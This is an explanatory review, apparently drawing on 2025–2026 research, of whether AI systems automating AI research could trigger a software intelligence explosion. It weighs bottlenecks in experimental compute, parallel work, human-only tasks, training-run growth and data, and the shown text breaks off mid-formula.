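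Greenblatt also imagines a company with all of OpenAI's resources whose employees think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. This company might make progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI. It would be a strange coincidence if better and faster researchers helped up to the level of OpenAI's current staff and no further. Someone who thinks compute is a bottleneck could reply that the slow company would have idle chips, while real researchers complain of having too few. Today's companies may therefore be near the point where chips start to hold them back.

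Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling at 30 times today's pace or higher. This rests partly on intuition, as Davidson finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't reach even ten times today's pace. Davidson very tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that effective compute will at some point grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. If each tenfold gain equals a year of recent progress, that would be five years of progress in less than one.

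### What researchers expect from their own projects

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies whose work involved such experiments. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee, equally skilled and thinking 30 times as fast, joined their company. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

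Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said the company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so extra thinking would not bring enormous gains.

The researchers expected AI to help more with small experiments than with large ones. Writing the code is often the slowest part of a small experiment, and AI could do that quickly. Large experiments have less to gain, because researchers usually find the bugs in small trial runs first. But small experiments can give the wrong answer. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that tested only on small models could have discarded this method, which later became standard.

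The interviewees disagreed on how much time AI could save by running experiments at the smallest useful scale. One expected the experimental part of a project to go 5% faster, another 15–20% faster, and a third ten times as fast. They were just as divided on how much choosing better experiments would help. One thought competent researchers already choose nearly as well as possible. Another suspected a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case an AI that could recognise them in advance would save a lot of compute.

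They thought that AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. The scenario involves 900 times as much research labour, which allows a rough comparison with the CES formula. With equal weights and fixed compute, a 2-fold gain corresponds to a σ of 0.5 and a 20-fold gain to a σ of about 0.93. At a σ of 1, research effort would rise 30-fold. Their guesses are therefore consistent with a ceiling, though possibly a very high one. Limits on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel could also explain part of the shortfall.

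The interviewees also differed on whether the extra speed would last. One expected a large jump followed by a fizzle, with the first three years' worth of progress in under four months but ten years' worth only after three or four years. Another expected an acceleration, with three years' worth in one year and ten years' worth within two. These answers can't settle the question, because they come from five people whom the interviewers knew through their professional networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. The interviewees also answered before AI agents did much research work.

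### How much compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimates that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues explain that this estimate defines experiments broadly, counting every training run that did not directly shape a released model. They cite 2026 estimates with similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models, but no newer figure for OpenAI.

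These numbers are hard to reconcile with The Information's report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's accounts class many experimental runs as training. If experiments took nine times as much compute as final runs, Whitfill and Wu's figure for OpenAI's experimental compute in 2024 is 27 times too low. That error would affect their estimates of σ only if the factor changed over time.

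If the 90% figure is right, OpenAI could not relieve a shortage of experimental compute by cutting final training runs. Even if it cancelled all of them, it would have only 11% more compute for experiments.

If experiments take a large share of spending, that also suggests a lower ceiling than the table gives, because the table weights the inputs equally. A company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity, so spending is a guide to the weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. If we treat the other two thirds as experimental compute, the ceiling at a σ of 0.8 is 5 instead of 16. This is a crude calculation, since the two thirds also include the final training runs.

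Nobody outside the companies knows how the 90% is split between small experiments and near-frontier ones. Knowing the split would be more useful than another estimate of the total, because it would help determine which of Whitfill and Wu's two measures of compute is right.

### Who still expects the bottleneck to bind

Evidence from 2026 has weakened the most pessimistic views. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

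Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons that the extra speed must have come largely from AI labour, because the growth of compute had not sped up, and that more labour should have made little difference if experiments were a severe bottleneck. The CES formula partly supports this argument. With equal weights and fixed compute, no amount of labour can quite double research effort if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5. Doubling it takes 5.4 times as much labour at a σ of 0.7, and four times as much at 1. A doubling is good evidence against a σ of 0.5 or less, but it hardly distinguishes 0.7, where more labour can raise research effort at most about fivefold, from 1, where there is no limit.

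Davidson therefore still considers a later compute bottleneck plausible. One reason is that some algorithms work well only at large scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives two examples: the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and mixture of experts, in which only part of a model processes each piece of text. AI researchers with small experiment budgets might never notice the next such algorithm. The more progress depends on these algorithms, the less researchers can gain from replacing large experiments with many small ones.

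Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who previously worked at Epoch AI, is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil says a software-only acceleration would require AI to use a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data so much better that the feedback continued for many orders of magnitude before fizzling out. The result might be ten years of progress in six months. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence in such an acceleration, and puts the chance at 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

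Erdil therefore accepts that the feedback exists but doubts how far it can go, given limits on both chips and data. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast episode, from 2025, Erdil expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to take another three decades. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that even the lower of their two probabilities is high enough to justify a serious plan.

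## Would running more AI researchers keep raising research output?

A company with plenty of chips for experiments could still run short of AI researchers, because running them also takes chips. Inference compute determines how many copies of a given model the company can run, and doubling it doubles the number of copies.

AI researchers compete for those chips with paying customers, experiments and training runs. Suppose a company runs AI researchers on 10 of every 100 research chips and uses the other 90 for experiments and training. Doubling the number of AI researchers takes 10 of those 90, which is a small loss. If the AI researchers already use 40 chips, doubling their number takes 40 of the other 60, and two thirds of the experiments and training have to stop. The company could take chips from customers instead, but it would lose revenue that helps buy more chips.

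Chips are rarely idle for lack of AI researchers. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that within a week, these models' share of the chips in one group of training workloads fell by 59%, and work on other models took up about 85% of the chips this freed. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that people will keep deciding who gets the chips, however good the models become. He considers this a lasting but not large source of friction.

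### What a more capable model adds

Cunningham and colleagues combine the number and the quality of AI researchers in one formula:

N = K × C^γ

N is the number of effective AI researchers, K is inference compute and C is capabilities. The exponent γ (gamma) measures how much the researchers' quality matters compared with their number. If capabilities rise by 1% and inference compute stays the same, the effective workforce grows by γ%.

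The effect on research effort also depends on how much AI researchers matter to research as a whole. Suppose they take 20% of the research budget. Adding 1% more of them costs 0.2% of the budget. If the company spends its money well, that 0.2% buys as much research effort here as it would anywhere else, so effort rises by 0.2%. Putting the two steps together gives

elasticity of research effort to capabilities = γ × inference's share of research spending

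The value of γ depends on the scale used to measure capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and on that scale they derive a γ of roughly 0.15 to 0.3 from a 2023 Epoch AI report. With that γ, one more ECI point has the same effect as running 16–35% more copies. Five more points, or about one doubling of the time horizon, have the same effect as running 2.1 to 4.5 times as many copies. The estimate is rough because it divides one study's result by another's, and the two studies used different tasks and generations of models.

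The spending share matters even more, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. The table shows how much research effort one extra ECI point would add at three possible shares.

| Inference's share of research spending | Extra research effort if γ is 0.15 | Extra research effort if γ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 50% | 8% | 16% |

The core feedback loop could therefore strengthen a great deal just because companies spend more of their budgets on AI researchers.

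### What OpenAI has disclosed

Published figures show how fast this use of compute has grown, but not how large it is. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a launch announcement from July, states that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. To grow that much, the share must have started at 1% or less, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. The figure also covers only compute, while the formula uses the share of all research spending, including salaries.

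Over the same six months, AI agents' internal use of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, grew about 22-fold. OpenAI cautions that these figures alone do not measure research progress.

The spending share can't keep growing at that pace. If it is now above 1%, it can't rise another hundredfold. Once it stops rising, the AI workforce can grow only through more total research compute or more efficient models. But a company that increases its use of something a hundredfold in six months is probably still learning how useful it is. If so, today's share understates how much AI researchers could contribute.

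OpenAI reported in September that, by mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, at the prices it charges outside developers. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, respectively. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

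Running time is a poor measure of output, since an agent that spends all day on a bad idea counts as much as one that succeeds. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, but it had more compute too, so the record can't be credited to agents alone.

### When copies duplicate each other's work

More AI researchers raise research output only if they can divide the work into different useful parts, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have still discovered only one algorithm. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that people modeling an intelligence explosion have overlooked this limit.

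Standard models, including Forethought's, allow for some duplicated work but assume that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. Trammell finds this implausible. If thousands of engineers joined a robot factory this morning, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing.

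AI research has similar delays. Each step of a training run starts from the result of the previous step, so extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. AI researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to try next. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". One example is software that lets teams of AI agents work together. At any given time, only a certain number of researchers can be useful with the existing technology, and raising that number itself requires research.

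Trammell distinguishes three cases by how quickly the limit rises. The example below uses invented numbers and is adapted from Forethought's toy model, in which each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much work as the last and doubles the AI workforce. In the example, the company already has as many AI researchers as it can use.

| How fast the limit rises | Growth in useful AI researchers per doubling of efficiency | Months for each doubling |
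|---|---|---|
| As fast as the AI workforce | 2-fold | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8, … |
| More slowly than the workforce, but faster than research gets harder | 1.7-fold | 2, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, … |
| Only as fast as research gets harder | 1.5-fold | 2, 2, 2, 2, … |

In the first case, the limit doesn't change the standard result. In the second, an intelligence explosion still happens, but later. In the third, automation may speed up progress, but progress doesn't keep accelerating. By the same arithmetic, a limit that rose even more slowly would make progress fizzle out.

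Data on past progress can't distinguish these cases. Trammell thinks the limit has rarely mattered so far, because research teams have usually grown slowly enough for their tools to keep up. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but considers the usual evidence for that prediction incomplete.

Lambert is more pessimistic. He calls the process "lossy self-improvement", because the more agents and compute a company uses, the more of their work goes to waste. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents. Some researchers can make good use of 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert expects AI models that direct other models to run into the same problem. The agents are also so similar that they tend to come up with the same solutions.

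He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If agents can share 90% of a job but one of them has to do the other 10% alone, three agents finish the job 2.5 times as fast as one, 30 agents 7.7 times as fast, and 300 agents 9.7 times as fast. Adding more agents can never make the work more than ten times as fast.

OpenAI's average of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is close to the first of Lambert's stages. Some OpenAI researchers are probably well beyond that, since a researcher at the 90th percentile spends about twelve times as much as the median researcher. These figures don't measure how much the additional agents achieve.

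Benchmarks give a little more information. OpenAI offers a setting for GPT‑5.6 that coordinates four agents by default. It raises the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 88.8% to 91.9%, taking less time but using more tokens. The gain is modest, although a model that already scores 88.8% has little room to improve. The tasks are also much smaller than a research project.

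### Better researchers instead of more

Running more copies is only one way to speed up research. Trammell points out that each AI researcher could also become more intelligent and develop better research taste much faster than people can. A researcher with good taste needs fewer attempts, so there is less work to divide among copies. Faster thinking would shorten the time spent thinking, but not the training runs.

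AI researchers may also be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with everything the original knows, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Replacing people with AI could therefore cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. There would still be a limit, though, and a fast-growing workforce might soon reach it again.

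Smarter researchers might get around the limit if they can do things that a larger number of weaker ones can't. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a better model counts as a larger number of the same researchers. If that were accurate, a cap on the effective workforce would limit the benefit of better models as well as the benefit of more researchers. But if one excellent researcher can see an idea that a thousand average ones would miss, the formula understates the value of better models.

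The lack of variety among AI copies is a serious weakness today. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, because the copies would share his biases. Companies can reshape a neural network far more easily than a human brain, so Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones. Companies would have to deliberately invest in training the AIs differently.

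To measure the limit, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and the same amount of time. If 1,000 agents achieved little more than 100 did, most of the extra work would be duplication or coordination. The time is fixed because ideas also get harder to find as a project goes on, which could be mistaken for the same effect. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit can rise.

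No one has run this experiment yet, so the closest evidence is METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns there.

### Tasks that only people can do

Even a perfectly coordinated AI workforce might have to wait for people. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. Tadepalli (2026) uses a similar model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* to work out when AI progress could sustain its own acceleration with a fixed number of chips and people.

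Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. These models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead models research as many tasks, only some of which AI can do, no matter how many copies are running.

Better AI technology then helps in two ways. It lets AI do a larger share of the tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, and it produces more output per chip on the tasks AI can already do, which Tadepalli calls efficiency. Doing a familiar task better counts as efficiency. An intelligence explosion requires both of these conditions:

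- **Efficiency:** λ × η > β
- **Capability:** λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which both kinds of improvement have to overcome. As in Jones's 1995 model, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress once researchers start to duplicate each other's work. A 1% improvement in AI technology raises output per chip by η (eta) percent and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) percent. σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. The closer σ is to 1, the less the human-only tasks hold back the rest, and the easier the second condition is to meet.

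If only the efficiency condition holds, people become the bottleneck. At Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, if AI could do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort to about six times what the human staff would manage alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. If no task could make up for another, those limits would be 2 and 10 times. A shortage of experimental compute limits research effort in the same way.

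If only the capability condition holds, AI labour runs short. Suppose an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's on any task both can do. With OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, research effort could reach at most 4.1 times what the staff would manage alone. The company would reach that limit once AI could do about three quarters of the tasks. Making AI capable of the remaining quarter would add nothing until the chips could supply more AI labour.

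In this model, people always have some tasks left to do, but an explosion is still possible, depending on how quickly their share of the work shrinks.

### Is the human share shrinking fast enough?

Tadepalli estimates a return for each condition, which holds if the return is above 1. The estimated return on efficiency is 1.07, because AI's output per chip grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The estimated return on capability is 3.45. Both conditions therefore hold on the central estimates, the first only narrowly. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

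No one has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the share of the work that still needs people from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The calculation assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no task longer than that. Given the range of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli counts only 46% of the growth in time horizons, because the rest came from more training compute.

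When Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values, both conditions held in 49% of them. Only the capability condition held in 37%, and only the efficiency condition in 7%. In this model, a shortage of AI labour is therefore a more likely obstacle than tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The growth of efficiency would be the most useful thing to measure, because it alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The model leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute, and because λ stays constant, it cannot represent Trammell's limit on parallel work.

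The estimate for capability may be too optimistic. A task can be short and still need human judgement, such as deciding which of two results to pursue. OpenAI reports that people still make such decisions, and that high-level planning makes up very little of its agents' output. People intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks.

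If 5% of research always needed people, Tadepalli's capability condition would eventually fail, however quickly AI took over the rest, but this could happen very late. With unlimited AI labour, research effort could first grow to 20 times what the human staff would manage alone, even if no task could substitute for another, and to about 2,200 times at Tadepalli's central value for σ.

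## Could progress stall because training runs cannot keep growing?

A better algorithm improves a company's models only after the company trains a model with it, which takes chips and time. This could stall an acceleration in three ways. Bigger training runs make more capable models, so capabilities could improve more slowly if runs stopped growing. Past improvements in algorithms may also have depended on ever bigger runs, in which case algorithmic progress would slow down too. And each new model takes months to train, which limits the speed of the core feedback loop even if runs never need to grow.

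### If compute grew more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, or algorithmic efficiency (A) times training compute (T):

time horizon = F(A × T)

Algorithmic efficiency improves as in Jones's model, except that experimental compute (E) takes the place of researchers:

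Ȧ ∝ E^λ × A^(1−β)

When experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for this ratio at OpenAI. They also estimate that 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. So if training and experimental compute both grow by 1%, the horizon grows by about 0.45% from the extra training compute and another 0.43% from better algorithms.

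If both kinds of compute quadruple every year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's trend from 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubles every year, the horizon takes fourteen months to double. If compute stops growing, progress gradually stops too.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between compute and time horizon by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family share algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line fits the results well over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The trend flattens slightly at the top of that range, and they do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

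They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, an AI that can do one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend predicts. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years. If the slight flattening is real, the delays grow, and an AI that can do one-week tasks half the time arrives seven years late instead of two.

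The dates already look outdated. If time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, as they have recently, they would grow from Claude Opus 4.6's twelve hours to a working month by mid-2027. The estimated delays are more useful than the dates, but they depend on a strong assumption.

The model has no term for research labour, human or AI, so it rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. Its estimate of how much a compute slowdown would slow progress therefore assumes that AI researchers don't matter much, and isn't evidence that they don't. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff to the equation, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. But they assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing only 1.6-fold a year, and AI labour could grow much faster. On their figures, if compute doubled every year instead of quadrupling,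 research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep the time horizon on trend, which would be hard to achieve by hiring people but may be possible with AI agents.

### How long can training runs keep growing?

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The world's stock of AI chips grows only about 3.3-fold a year, so the largest runs need a rising share of it. If a run uses 1% of the world's chips today and no company can get more than 10%, runs can keep growing at this rate for roughly 6 to 12 years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the stock of chips. In the model above, if growth in all research compute slowed from 4.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year, the growth of the time horizon would slow by about a fifth but not stall.

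Money could run out sooner. A company that spent $100 billion on compute this year and tripled its spending every year would be spending more than US GDP within six years. Cunningham and colleagues call this possibility "run out of GDP", meaning that productivity may not grow fast enough to pay for the investment. Cheaper chips would help, but compute would grow much more slowly once spending stopped multiplying. The slowdown in OpenAI's projections suggests the company expected something like this before the end of the decade.

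Data centres also need land, electricity and the consent of people who live nearby. According to figures the economists cite from The Economist, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years. Some of those developers will have built elsewhere, so these figures overstate the loss of compute. This evidence makes it doubtful that training runs will keep growing at the old pace for another decade, but it doesn't suggest that growth will stop soon.

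### Do better algorithms need bigger runs?

An earlier study estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced that gain. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. For most components, the increase was less than twofold. Together, the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

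Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they varied the size of the models. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to make fairly poor predictions, and 29 times as much to make better ones. Extending this trend to the scale of 2023 implies that the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and this gain also grows with scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers can account for.

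A developer who had kept training at a small scale would have seen far less progress. With 10^16 operations, the gain over the whole period might have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ideas that became more valuable as training runs grew. If so, a limit on the size of runs would also slow measured algorithmic progress.

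The measured growth rate of algorithmic efficiency depends on which model is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary transformer, so it shows no growth by that comparison.

These results are extrapolated from small experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Small errors in the LSTM trend would change the 352-fold figure a lot. The study also stops at 2023, before companies relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks such as coding problems.

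Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large training runs, and consider an extreme case. Suppose an algorithm can use only a certain amount of training compute, and better algorithms raise that limit. Once the algorithms can use every chip a company has, AI researchers could still produce better ones, but these would add nothing until the company bought more chips.

But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were working at companies whose runs kept growing. If compute had been fixed, they would have had no reason to look for such algorithms and no way to test them. They might have looked for ways to get more out of small runs instead, as university laboratories do now. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could do the same. Nobody knows whether they would find as much, because no leading company has ever had to try.

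Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how much this should change estimates of r, the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient. But part of that gain comes from the larger run. If the company used the 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 operations, the 2025 algorithms might need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, so the gain would be 2.5-fold.

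Davidson considers this correction small, because companies probably compare models only months apart, before runs have grown much. But even in this example, it lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter. That would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9, so progress would fizzle out instead of exploding. The correction is minor only if r is well above 1. Companies could resolve this by running the second test and publishing the result.

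### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

More recently, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with considerably fewer. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

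Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The disclosure is good evidence that Anthropic did not need record-breaking runs to build leading models in 2026. It also makes an early stall less likely, since a company that gets this far with modest runs can presumably still afford larger ones. And it weakens the idea that algorithms improve only when runs grow. How much it weakens that idea depends on how much compute Anthropic's earlier models used, which the company has not published. If its runs grew tenfold in two years and ended just under 10^26, algorithms that work better in large runs could still explain much of the gain.

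"Most" also allows exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations. The statement also doesn't cover unreleased models. Anthropic's charts include three of these, and the one from November is much more capable than Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

A small training run can also depend on a very large research programme. If experiments use nine tenths of a company's research compute, a model trained with 10^26 operations may have needed 10^27 in total. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's own share of Anthropic's recent speed-up falls below half once growth in research compute is taken into account. Kaplan's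 figures are therefore evidence against a bottleneck on training compute, but not against one on compute in general.

### The months it takes to train a new model

Burtsev includes a delay in the feedback loop, partly to account for the time it takes to train the next model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, puts the training time for a leading model at about three months. If training always took that long, the loop could run at most four times a year.

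Training time can change as algorithms become more efficient. If a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can train a more capable model in the same three months, or an equally capable one in six weeks. The six-week run works only if the company can still spread it over all its chips.

Forethought's median guess is that, after full automation, software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, an AI company also has to halve its training time, which takes one more doubling of software. That makes six doublings instead of five, or about 20% more. In a very aggressive scenario, where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, it takes two doublings instead of one. Retraining therefore slows an acceleration but doesn't stop it, and the slowdown is largest in the fastest scenarios.

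This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. The delay is much longer if full automation arrives suddenly, while runs still take months. Forethought simulated this case with half the compute going to research and half to continuous retraining. The table shows how long software then takes to reach infinity in the simulation. In practice, it would reach some other limit first.

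| Doublings of software needed to double the pace of progress | Without retraining | With an initial run of 30 days | With an initial run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If the initial training run takes 100 days, an explosion in under ten months requires very extreme assumptions. It is much more plausible if the run takes 30 days, which Kaplan's disclosure suggests is realistic. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second completes 10^26 operations in 29 days.

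The simulation also leaves out improvements that don't require a new model. Companies can make an existing model cheaper to run, give it better tools or train it further on particular tasks, and those gains reach the AI researchers within days. But some steps in a training run have to happen in sequence, so runs can't get shorter indefinitely. Once they reach their minimum length, the loop can speed up only if each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last.

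### When better models pay for more chips

So far, the supply of chips has been either fixed or set from outside. But better models earn more money, which buys more chips and data, which make the next models better still. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. It now has three parts, and their sum must be greater than 1:

- **Better algorithms:** this is the core feedback loop.
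- **Bigger and better training:** more capable models earn money, which pays for training compute and data. This can work even if algorithms never improve.
- **More research:** more capable models earn money, which pays for experiments and AI researchers, and these find better algorithms.

Each algorithmic improvement affects later ones, and this self-feedback strengthens the first and third parts. The formula divides both parts by one minus the self-feedback elasticity.

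With the earlier figures of 0.3 for the core loop and 0.4 for self-feedback, the first part is 0.5, which is too low on its own for a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose that 1% more capability raises revenue by 0.4%, and that the other two parts are 0.32 and 0.24. The total is then 1.06, which is just enough. If revenue rises by only 0.3%, those two parts fall to 0.24 and 0.18, and the total of 0.92 is too low. So a company's progress could accelerate even if its software loop is far too weak on its own, provided customers pay enough for each improvement.

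The economic loop is slower than the core loop, though. A company can try a new algorithm as soon as its researchers write it. To turn a better model into more compute, it has to win customers or persuade investors, order chips, and wait for builders to finish a data centre and connect it to the grid. The loop through the whole economy is slower still. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

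This slower loop could revive progress after a fizzle. Suppose AI researchers run out of chips for experiments and the acceleration dies down. The company still has much better models than before, and sells them. Two years later, the revenue has bought several times as many chips, the queue of untested ideas is shorter, and making the AI researchers more capable once again speeds up research. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even if a software intelligence explosion never happens or quickly levels off, AI could still cause an explosion by improving chip technology and eventually automating chip production. This explosion would start more gradually, but could become very fast.

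The economic loop can also make a slowdown worse. Revenue at the leading companies has grown about threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors, not customers, fund most of the spending. This speeds up the loop while investors are optimistic, because companies can buy chips years before their models earn the money. If a fizzle convinced investors that the expected revenue would not come, they could cut funding just when companies needed more chips to restart progress.

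## Could a shortage of data stop the acceleration?

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of human text. Companies then train it further on data that they mostly have to buy or make. Some of this data is demonstrations, in which an expert works through a task step by step. The rest is graded tasks for reinforcement learning, each with an environment to work in, such as a copy of a website, and a way to score the result. Models could also learn from long real-world projects, but hardly anyone records those in a usable form.

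Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between shortages of quantity, quality and coverage in these sources. More encyclopedia articles would add quantity, and expert solutions to harder maths problems would add quality. Data lack coverage when they contain nothing about a skill, such as operating a particular factory machine. Forethought thinks shortages of quantity and quality already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. Progress continued at the same pace in 2025 because new techniques such as reinforcement learning made up for the shortage of good internet text.

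### How a shortage weakens the loop

A standard formula for the errors a model makes when it predicts text shows why data can become a bottleneck:

error = floor + a/N^p + b/D^q

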